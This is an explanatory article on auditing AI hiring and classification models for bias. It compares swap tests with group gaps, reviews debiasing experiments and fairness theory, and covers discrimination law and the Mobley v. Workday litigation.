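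A gentler edit worked better in the admissions task. When Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average across races, the admission rate rose from 49.8% to 62.8% for Black applicants and fell from 62.0% to 57.5% for White applicants. The 12.2-point gap favoring White applicants became a 5.3-point gap favoring Black applicants.

The repair did not transfer reliably to other prompts. When the researchers put the applicants' details in a bulleted list, the same kind of edit lowered the average admission rate from 41% to about 4%. Moving the edit from admissions to hiring had more apparent success, reducing the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, though deleting a random subspace also reduced it, to 4.0. The edit by Karvonen and Marks transferred much better, perhaps because it covered every layer or their models were larger.

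Testing parts one at a time can also miss those that back each other up. Suppose two neurons are both active when an applicant is a woman, and a screener subtracts five points if either is active. Switching off one neuron leaves the penalty in place, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, although switching off both would remove the penalty. The risk may be greater for race than for gender, because *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, cites evidence that information about race is more scattered across layers.

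In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) had models guess patients' race from clinical notes with indirect cues, such as a need for an interpreter. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients Asian. Neurons linked to indirect cues for Asian patients were more active than those linked to explicit racial terms, but intervening on the indirect-cue neurons changed the answers less than intervening on the others. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network compensated.

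Setting the explicit-term neurons to strongly negative values eliminated the "Asian" answers, and Llama then classified about 80% of the patients correctly. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the patients were all White and the model had three options, so blocking "Asian" left only one wrong answer. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons influence diagnosis or treatment.

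### Using internal evidence in an audit

Outside auditors usually cannot run these tests on commercial models because they don't have the weights. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could edit only the open models. Testing an open model as a substitute is risky because models can be biased in different ways. In the clinical notes, Mistral's most common error was to label White patients Black, whereas Llama mostly labeled them Asian.

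An auditor with access to a model's internals can do more than confirm the result of a swap test, such as checking whether several cues act through the same representation and whether a repair still works with new names, prompts and companies. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) distinguish fair outcomes from a fair process, such as a résumé screener that relies only on features related to skill. They found only a handful of natural language processing studies that had used explanation methods to investigate bias, almost all about hate speech. Editing a model's internals now provides more direct evidence about the process.

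That evidence cannot show which uses of group membership are fair. Suppose a hiring assistant gives disabled applicants lower scores but also offers them accommodations at interviews, and both behaviors depend on the same direction in its activations. Removing the direction would end both. An auditor could show this by experiment, but would need a standard from outside the model to decide which behavior should stay.

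## Reading correlational and causal results together

Most auditors see only a model's outputs, so their evidence is usually group gaps and swap effects. When these disagree, auditors have to work out whether one is wrong or whether they measure different things.

Chen and colleagues compared the two measures using BERT and ALBERT, which are small, older language models. They trained both models to identify people's occupations from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. For each occupation, they then calculated the group gap in true positive rates (TPR) and the matching swap effect.

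A positive number means a bias in favor of women. The two numbers differed for most occupations, and the swap effect was closer to zero for nearly all of them. For a few, including DJ and pastor, the two numbers had opposite signs.

The edit itself may account for some of the difference. Chen and colleagues list swaps for pronouns and titles but not first names, so an edited biography could introduce "Alice" and then call her "he". Such an edit would hardly change the output of a model that inferred gender mainly from the name.

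### Turning the gendered words up and down

To see what each measure responds to, Chen and colleagues multiplied their simple word-counting classifier's weights on gendered words by a factor w. As w rose above 1, both measures generally grew, and when w was negative, the bias mostly changed direction. Both measures can therefore detect bias that comes from gendered words. When w was zero, only group gaps remained, because other words were also associated with gender.

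With the weights unchanged, the two measures had opposite signs for seven occupations. The table gives the figures in percentage points for six of them and omits filmmaker, whose published figures are inconsistent.

| Occupation | Group gap | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 |
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 |
| Psychologist | +3.6 | −0.3 |
| Poet | +2.8 | −1.0 |
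| Architect | +0.2 | −3.0 |

In most rows, one of the numbers is close to zero, and Chen and colleagues give no margins of error. A safer reading is that one measure shows a gap and the other shows little or none. The DJs resemble Screener A, which had a group gap without a swap effect. The pastors resemble Screener B. Words such as "she" made the classifier less likely to recognize a pastor, but other words in the women's biographies offset this effect.

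An auditor who runs the swap on real texts can reconcile the two results. With every term a selection rate, the gap in favor of men is:

group gap = (women's texts presented as men's − women's texts unchanged) + (men's texts unchanged − women's texts presented as men's)

The first bracket is the effect of the cue on women's texts. The second compares the two groups' texts under the same cue. The brackets are 0 and 20 points for Screener A, and 20 and −20 points for Screener B.

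### Training a model to pass one of the tests

If both measures captured the same bias, training that reduced one should also reduce the other. Chen and colleagues tried several methods. One adds a gender-swapped copy of every training text, so that gendered words no longer help to predict the label. Another, reweighting, leaves the texts alone but makes rare combinations of group and label count for more:

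weight = share in the group × share with the label / share with both

For example, if women are half of all the people but 15% of the surgeons, each female surgeon counts 0.5 / 0.15 = 3.3 times, and each male surgeon counts 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.59 times.

The next table shows the results for BERT on the biographies. The gaps are root-mean-square averages over the occupations, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Group gap | Swap effect |
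|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| With swapped copies | 95.65% | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| Reweighted | 95.51% | 4.63 | 0.38 |
| Reweighted, with swapped copies | 95.78% | 4.60 | 0.15 |

Training on swapped copies removed 90% of the swap effect but only 13% of the group gap, and the smaller drop could easily be variation between training runs. A developer who checked only the swap effect would have thought the problem was solved. Reweighting reduced both measures, and both were low when the methods were combined.

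Swapping earlier in training did not help. Zari is a version of ALBERT pretrained with swapped text. After ordinary training on the biographies, its group gap was 8.4 points and its swap effect was 2.8, both about the same as for standard ALBERT.

The methods' results conflicted more on a second task, detecting toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. The groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. Chen and colleagues used 42,523 comments for training. In the table, a positive number means BERT flagged comments about women more often.

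| Training | Group gap, all comments | Swap effect, all comments | Group gap, toxic comments | Swap effect, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 | −2.77 | +2.33 |
| With swapped copies | −3.02 | +0.25 | −2.62 | +0.36 |
| Reweighted | −1.44 | +1.44 | +2.09 | +4.92 |
| Reweighted, with swapped copies | −1.76 | +0.33 | +0.56 | +1.08 |

After ordinary training, BERT flagged comments about men as toxic more often than comments about women, but changing a comment's subject from men to women made BERT more likely to flag it. Much of the difference in flagging rates between the two groups reflects the labels. Annotators called 12.1% of the training comments about men toxic and 10.0% of those about women, so a classifier that matched the labels perfectly would still flag comments about men more often, by roughly 2.1 percentage points.

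Reweighting halved the group gap for all comments but increased the swap effect by more than half. For toxic comments, it reversed the group gap and doubled the swap effect. Chen and colleagues do not explain why, but the formula counts a toxic comment about women 1.08 times and one about men 0.90 times. The classifier therefore probably learned to treat words for women as a stronger sign of toxicity, which would have offset whatever else made it flag comments about men. In the biographies, both measures tended to favor whichever sex was more common in an occupation, so relying less on gender could reduce both. But when the two measures point in opposite directions, reducing one can increase the other.

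Combining reweighting with swapped copies brought both measures closer to zero than ordinary training did. The estimates for toxic comments are rough, since some varied by about two points between runs. Chen and colleagues also tested only two tasks and two genders.

A Dutch experiment had a better result with swapped text alone. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, trained a Dutch version of BERT on posts with the names of social groups swapped, and reported improvements in counterfactual and group fairness. But they generated 6 to 19 times as many posts as the 2,649 they started with, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training data. Some swaps also made no sense, such as one that turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

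### Evidence from newer models

For newer models, the evidence on the biographies comes from separate studies. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* found a large group gap in Llama 3.1, which was 28.5 points without an instruction meant to reduce bias and 28.9 with it. *Compared to What?* found that swapping gender changed a Qwen3 model's answers only slightly more often than paraphrasing did. These results resemble the pattern in BERT, but the models and the samples of biographies differ, so they do not establish that any one newer model has both a large gap and a small swap effect.

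Group gaps also depend on the metric. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) puts the gap for GPT-4.1 mini at about 0.02 to 0.045 in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct case above an incorrect one. This gap can't be compared with Llama's numerically much larger TPR gap, because AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and the TPR measures how many it gets right.

Two experiments from 2026 tested the explanation suggested by the word-counting classifier, that the group influences models through other details. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each application appeared twice, with the same applicant details but a different neighborhood. One version used the applicant's actual neighborhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other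 used a mostly White neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often than the White-neighborhood versions. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for White neighborhoods. A name swap would not have detected these gaps, because the applications contained no names. However, the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, a much more direct signal than a zip code. Instructions against bias did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

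A proxy effect like this may be partly justified if the proxy predicts the outcome. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured how much reliance on a proxy the evidence supports. Four models chose which of two invented patients should get priority. Some fields in the patients' records differed between two groups, but the prompts never mentioned the groups. Wu and Xiao changed one patient's group-linked fields to the values the patient would have had in the other group and measured the change in the probability of choosing that patient.

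In one condition, the fields did not predict risk. Switching them had no effect on average on the output of a regression fitted to 80 labeled examples, but it changed the language models' choices by 21 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 29 points (GPT-5.6 Terra). Wu and Xiao then made the fields informative enough that switching them changed the regression's output by 23 points. The effect on the language models hardly changed; for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 24 points in the first condition and 21 in the second. An auditor who saw only the size of the effect could not have told whether a model's reliance on the fields was justified.

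The models may have been reacting to the scale more than to the group. When Wu and Xiao replaced labels running from "level 1" to "level 4" with arbitrary letter codes, the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 8.6 points to −1.5. In a test with real hospital records, where the group-linked fields were unordered categories, the average effect was 0.2 points. The percentage in the mortgage prompts is also an ordered number, so a model might likewise treat a higher value as a higher risk.

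### When counterfactual fairness matches a group measure

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness nearly always agrees with demographic parity, a group measure. If the two always agreed, an auditor could skip the causal model.

A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on a person's unobserved causes and not on anything their group affects. If those causes have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, which means they satisfy demographic parity. Unequal selection rates would then be enough to show that a system is not counterfactually fair. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the same holds for the Berkeley admissions data if there is no confounding. The overall gap between men and women would then rule out counterfactual fairness, even though admission rates within departments were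 similar.

The argument fails if a confounder affects the prediction. Suppose race does not affect where people grow up, but the two are associated, and a screener shortlists 60% of applicants who grew up in the north and 50% of those who grew up in the south, regardless of race. If 20% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants grew up in the south, the screener shortlists 58% of White applicants and 55% of Black applicants. The screener is counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's race would not change where they grew up, but it does not satisfy demographic parity.

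Rosenblatt and Witter also argue from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. They take any prediction that satisfies demographic parity and define the person's unobserved cause as the prediction itself. The prediction then depends only on that cause, so it is counterfactually fair in the model they have built. They acknowledge that this works because they can choose the causal model, and that earlier researchers had shown it can fail when the model is fixed.

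Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that a quantity invented for a proof need not correspond to any real cause. Silva, who helped to develop counterfactual fairness, gives a counterexample that works like this. Women's test scores average 60 and men's average 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. A screener uses:

adjusted score = (test score − group average) / 10

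If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the adjusted scores have the same distribution for men and women, so demographic parity holds. A woman who scored 75 gets an adjusted score of 1.5. What she would have got as a man depends on the correlation ρ between the test scores that the same person would achieve as a woman and as a man:

expected adjusted score as a man = ρ × 1.5

If ρ is 1, she would have scored 85 as a man, and her adjusted score would still be 1.5. If ρ is 0.5, her adjusted score as a man would average only 0.75, and the screener is not counterfactually fair. Nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man, so we cannot determine ρ from data. Silva is right that the equivalence does not hold in general, and an auditor who finds equal selection rates cannot conclude that the system is counterfactually fair.

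*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the group measure that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data became biased.

| Source of bias in the data | Example | Measure equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects the recorded outcome but not the true one | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group | Demographic parity |
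| Group and outcome both affect who is in the data | Hospitals have lab results mainly for people who are ill or well off | Equalized odds |
| Group and other features both affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for people who chose it, partly because of their finances | Calibration |

They tested this by adding each kind of bias to census data with an invented protected attribute. Each time, a counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.004 of satisfying the matching measure but missed the other two by 0.08 to 0.82.

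The equivalences hold only under three strong assumptions. No confounder may link the group to the other variables, and no effects may cancel out exactly, as they do for Screener B. The group also cannot affect the true outcome through features that predict that outcome. The accounting example violates the third assumption if experience makes people better accountants and earlier discrimination affected who gained experience.

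These equivalences do not hold for an ordinary swap test because, as *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) points out, swapping a word in a prompt leaves out the person's unobserved causes.

### A guide to the four combinations

In this guide, "no" means that the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

| Group gap | Swap effect | Example | Explanations still open | Next test |
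|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Screener A | Relevant differences between applicants, proxies, faulty labels, or a cue the model barely notices | Compare equally qualified applicants, then swap proxies and other cues |
| No | Yes | Screener B | A penalty that stronger applications offset, or an artifact of the test | Repeat the swap on real applications, with baseline edits |
| Yes | Yes | Screener B with Screener A's applicants | The cue may explain all of the gap, part of it or none | Run the swap on the same applications and split the gap |
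| No | No | Screener A with equally experienced men and women | No bias in this output, effects that cancel between subgroups, or bias in another output | Break the results down by subgroup and test other outputs |

**A gap without a swap effect.** For Screener A, comparing only experienced applicants would close the gap. The auditor would then need to ask whether the job requires experience. If a gap remained among equally qualified applicants, swapping neighborhoods, colleges or hobbies one at a time could show which details the model uses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares other cues the auditor could try, including dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels.

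**A swap effect without a gap.** Screener B's penalty is real, and would produce a gap if the next group of women had less experience. But a swap effect can also be an artifact of the test. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between résumés, minority applicants seemed to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. The models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie. An auditor should rule out such artifacts before concluding that strong applications are offsetting a real penalty.

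A screener can show both a gap and a swap effect. If Screener B received Screener A's applicants, it would shortlist 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Presenting the women as men would raise their rate to 40%, so the cue accounts for 10 points of the gap and experience for the other 20. Presenting the men as women would lower their rate to 45%, which attributes 15 points to each. The splits differ because the penalty applies only to experienced applicants, and more of the men are experienced. The auditor should report both splits. If the swap effect and the gap have opposite signs, as in the toxicity data, the cue cannot explain the gap, and removing its influence could widen the gap.

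Sometimes neither approach finds a gap. In one test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the callback gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, so the data ruled out a gap of more than about half a point. Other outputs may still differ. In the mortgage experiment, Mistral 7B denied the two versions of an application at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version, which could give those applicants more to fix before reapplying. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no significant average effect of demographics on freelancers' scores, but the model weighted the same qualifications differently across groups.

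Small differences in scores can also matter more when an employer can select only some applicants. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested ten language models on two tasks with limited places. Common metrics based on average performance or on the distance between groups' scores did not reliably identify which models produced unequal selections. If an employer interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, the auditor should apply the same cutoff and count how many of the ten come from each group.

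## Using the results as evidence of discrimination in law

Swap effects and group gaps can support different kinds of discrimination claims in court. A swap effect is mainly evidence of disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A group gap is the usual starting point for a claim of disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The close counterparts in European law are direct and indirect discrimination.

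### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against job discrimination, bans unfavorable treatment "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that a court can test for this by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. A swap test does the same with a résumé. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 relies on a comparison between how a person was treated and how someone of another origin was, or would have been, treated in a comparable situation.

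An average swap effect does not identify which applicants were harmed. Of the 40 women Screener B rejected, 20 had experience and would have made the shortlist as men, while the other 20 would have missed it anyway. A claimant would therefore want to rerun her own application with only the cue changed, and to repeat both versions if the model's answers vary.

American claimants generally also have to prove intent, and a swap test measures only what the software does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the lawsuit against Workday, recounts a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who use it do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination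 would require the employer to know. Swapping colleges would expose the tool's behavior, but a claimant would need emails, test reports or testimony to show who knew about it. Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent, so a swap test comes closer to proving it.

Title VII also protects White and male applicants. Gao and colleagues found that several newer models favored Black names or women's names. An employer using such a model could face claims from the applicants it disadvantaged.

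### Disparate impact

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

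EU law similarly prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Screener A has a swap effect of zero, but it shortlists 60% of men and 40% of women. Its owner would have to show that the job requires experience, and could not use the zero swap effect as a defense.

The group gap alone may not be enough for the claimant either. If a screening tool decides by itself who gets an interview, its selection rates show the disparity it produces. But if recruiters see its scores and make their own choices, a gap in interviews could come from the scores or the recruiters. The claimant could compare the scores between groups, or check whether the gap in interviews widened after the employer started using the tool.

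Neither a group gap nor a swap effect shows whether a better practice exists. Someone has to build or find an alternative and compare its accuracy and group gap with those of the current practice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, reweighting the training data cut BERT's group gap by more than a third with almost no loss of accuracy. A similar result for a hiring tool would be useful evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. But an employer could not give women a lower cutoff, because a 1991 amendment to Title VII bans adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

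A separate law covers age discrimination. It allows an employer to defend a practice by showing that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

### The four-fifths rule

American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a rough way to decide when to suspect disparate impact. Under the rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A screener that shortlists 35% of one group and 50% of another fails, because its impact ratio is 35 / 50 = 0.70.

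The ratio ignores how many people applied, as these invented cases show:

| Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Impact ratio | Gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 410 of 1,000 | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| 40 of 2,000 | 30 of 2,000 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

An employer with 20 applicants per group can fail the rule by chance, while one with 1,000 per group can pass despite a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance. When selection rates are very low, a gap of half a percentage point can be enough to fail it. American courts therefore often consider statistical significance as well. Chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than two standard errors.

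The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a screener passes 98% of one group and 92% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, although the second group's rejection rate is four times as high.

Passing the four-fifths rule is not a defense to a claim of disparate treatment. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names in Gao and colleagues' test corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but some applicants could still have lost an interview because of it.

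### What audit rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. Under the city's rules, an auditor calculates them for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool produces scores, the auditor bases the ratios on the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Using the median can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another, equally large group score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of all applicants, it might interview 13% of one group and 7% of the other, for a ratio of 0.54.

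The required categories do not include age or disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. City staff had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially.

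California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment regulations, effective October 1, 2025. The amendments apply existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, can count as evidence in a discrimination case, but the regulations do not require any particular calculation.

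The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Article 10 of the 2024 text requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. Like the California rules, the article does not require a particular metric.

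Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring software. Companies should check the current consolidated text for the applicable date.

### US policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had earlier supported the plaintiff in the Workday case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency had cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted.

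Applicants can still sue for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips predicted few or no new federal cases of this kind but more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

States have also passed new laws. According to Mills, since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, but this evidence does not guarantee protection.

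### The Workday case

The main American test of these ideas is *Mobley v. Workday*. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use AI hiring tools, and two-thirds are reportedly Workday customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 without success. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which suggests both his race and his age.

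The court dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, explains that one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice.

Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers, which is hundreds of people in every million. One person's results are also not independent, because the same weakness in a résumé can lead to many rejections.

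In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let an amended complaint proceed. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated rejecting or advancing candidates to it, whether software or a person does that work. Law and the Workplace reports that the number and timing of Mobley's rejections, together with his allegation of biased training data, made disparate impact plausible. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Since then, the case has mainly concerned differences in outcomes between groups.

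In May 2025, Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide group action over alleged age discrimination. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that she treated the alleged use of Workday's recommendation system as a uniform policy affecting all applicants over 40. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

Workday then argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, agree, according to HR Dive. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The same statistics could therefore support an applicant's federal age claim in her court but not in a federal court in Chicago or Atlanta.

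Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 decided which claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

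Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, after dismissing an earlier version in March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that a screening tool could detect such conditions from an application. Hughes now alleges that tools can infer illness from proxies, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. An auditor could test this by removing an employment gap from a résumé and checking whether the score rises. If it did, the auditor would still need to find out whether the tool penalizes all gaps or particularly those that suggest illness.

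The plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action in September 2026. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age group. A hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### The evidence each side would need

The plaintiffs need records of each applicant's group and score, the job they applied for, the features the employer had switched on, and the outcome of the application. Much of this is hard to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the data. The plaintiffs have also sought data from the employers, but some employers told them to ask Workday.

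The judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore announce that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs what it found. She did order the company to give the plaintiffs the workforce reports it files with the government. These reports count employees by race, sex and type of job, so they cannot show what share of applicants passed screening. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that she said even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence of disparate impact.

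If the plaintiffs get the applicant data, they should compare people who applied for the same job. Combining employers can create a gap that none of them has, as in this invented example:

| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants shortlisted | 42 of 70 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
| Black applicants shortlisted | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

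The combined impact ratio is 0.67, but only because more Black applicants applied to the more selective employer.

In its November filings, Workday disputes the link between its software and the rejections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

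Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail at any employer and the accounts come from people who joined the lawsuit. Complete records from both sets of employers would be much more informative, especially if some employers switched a feature on during the period. The plaintiffs could then check whether gaps between groups grew more at those employers than at the others.

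Workday's best evidence would be similar scores and selection rates for different groups within the same jobs. If a gap remained, Workday would need to show that the scores predict job performance and answer any proposed alternative. HR Dive reports that Workday's public defense is that its technology considers only job qualifications and that customers control hiring. The first point does not rule out disparate impact, because Screener A also considers only a qualification.

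### From a general model to a vendor's product

Gaebler and colleagues proposed adapting correspondence experiments to hiring models because existing regulations gave little guidance on how to audit them. The moderate differences they found by race and gender mostly persisted when they changed the application materials or how they framed the task. This consistency makes the findings more reliable for the models they tested, but does not show how a vendor's product behaves.

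Workday's disputed features illustrate the difficulty. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says two different companies built them using different training data, and each customer configures them. Even a vendor that uses a well-known language model may add its own prompt, training and cutoff. Vohra and Ravikiran note that earlier bias studies differ in models, test materials, cues and measures all at once, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

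A general model could even have the opposite bias. The open models that Karvonen and Marks tested favored Morehouse graduates, but Mobley's lawyers suggest that his Morehouse degree may have counted against him.

A useful swap test would submit matched résumés to the vendor's product with the employer's settings. If changing the college lowered the score, the plaintiffs could link part of a gap between groups to a specific résumé detail. Age would be harder to test, because changing a graduation year from 1995 to 2015 may also require removing 20 years of work. To test the function that finds past applicants, the auditor would have to add matched profiles to the pool it searches.

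Employers are better placed than applicants to run such tests. CDF Labor Law advises them to negotiate rights to their applicant data, scores and any bias-test results before signing a contract with a vendor. They should also keep a record of each version of the software and its settings. The proposed classes in the Workday case cover six years of applications, and a test of the current software might not show how earlier versions treated those applicants.
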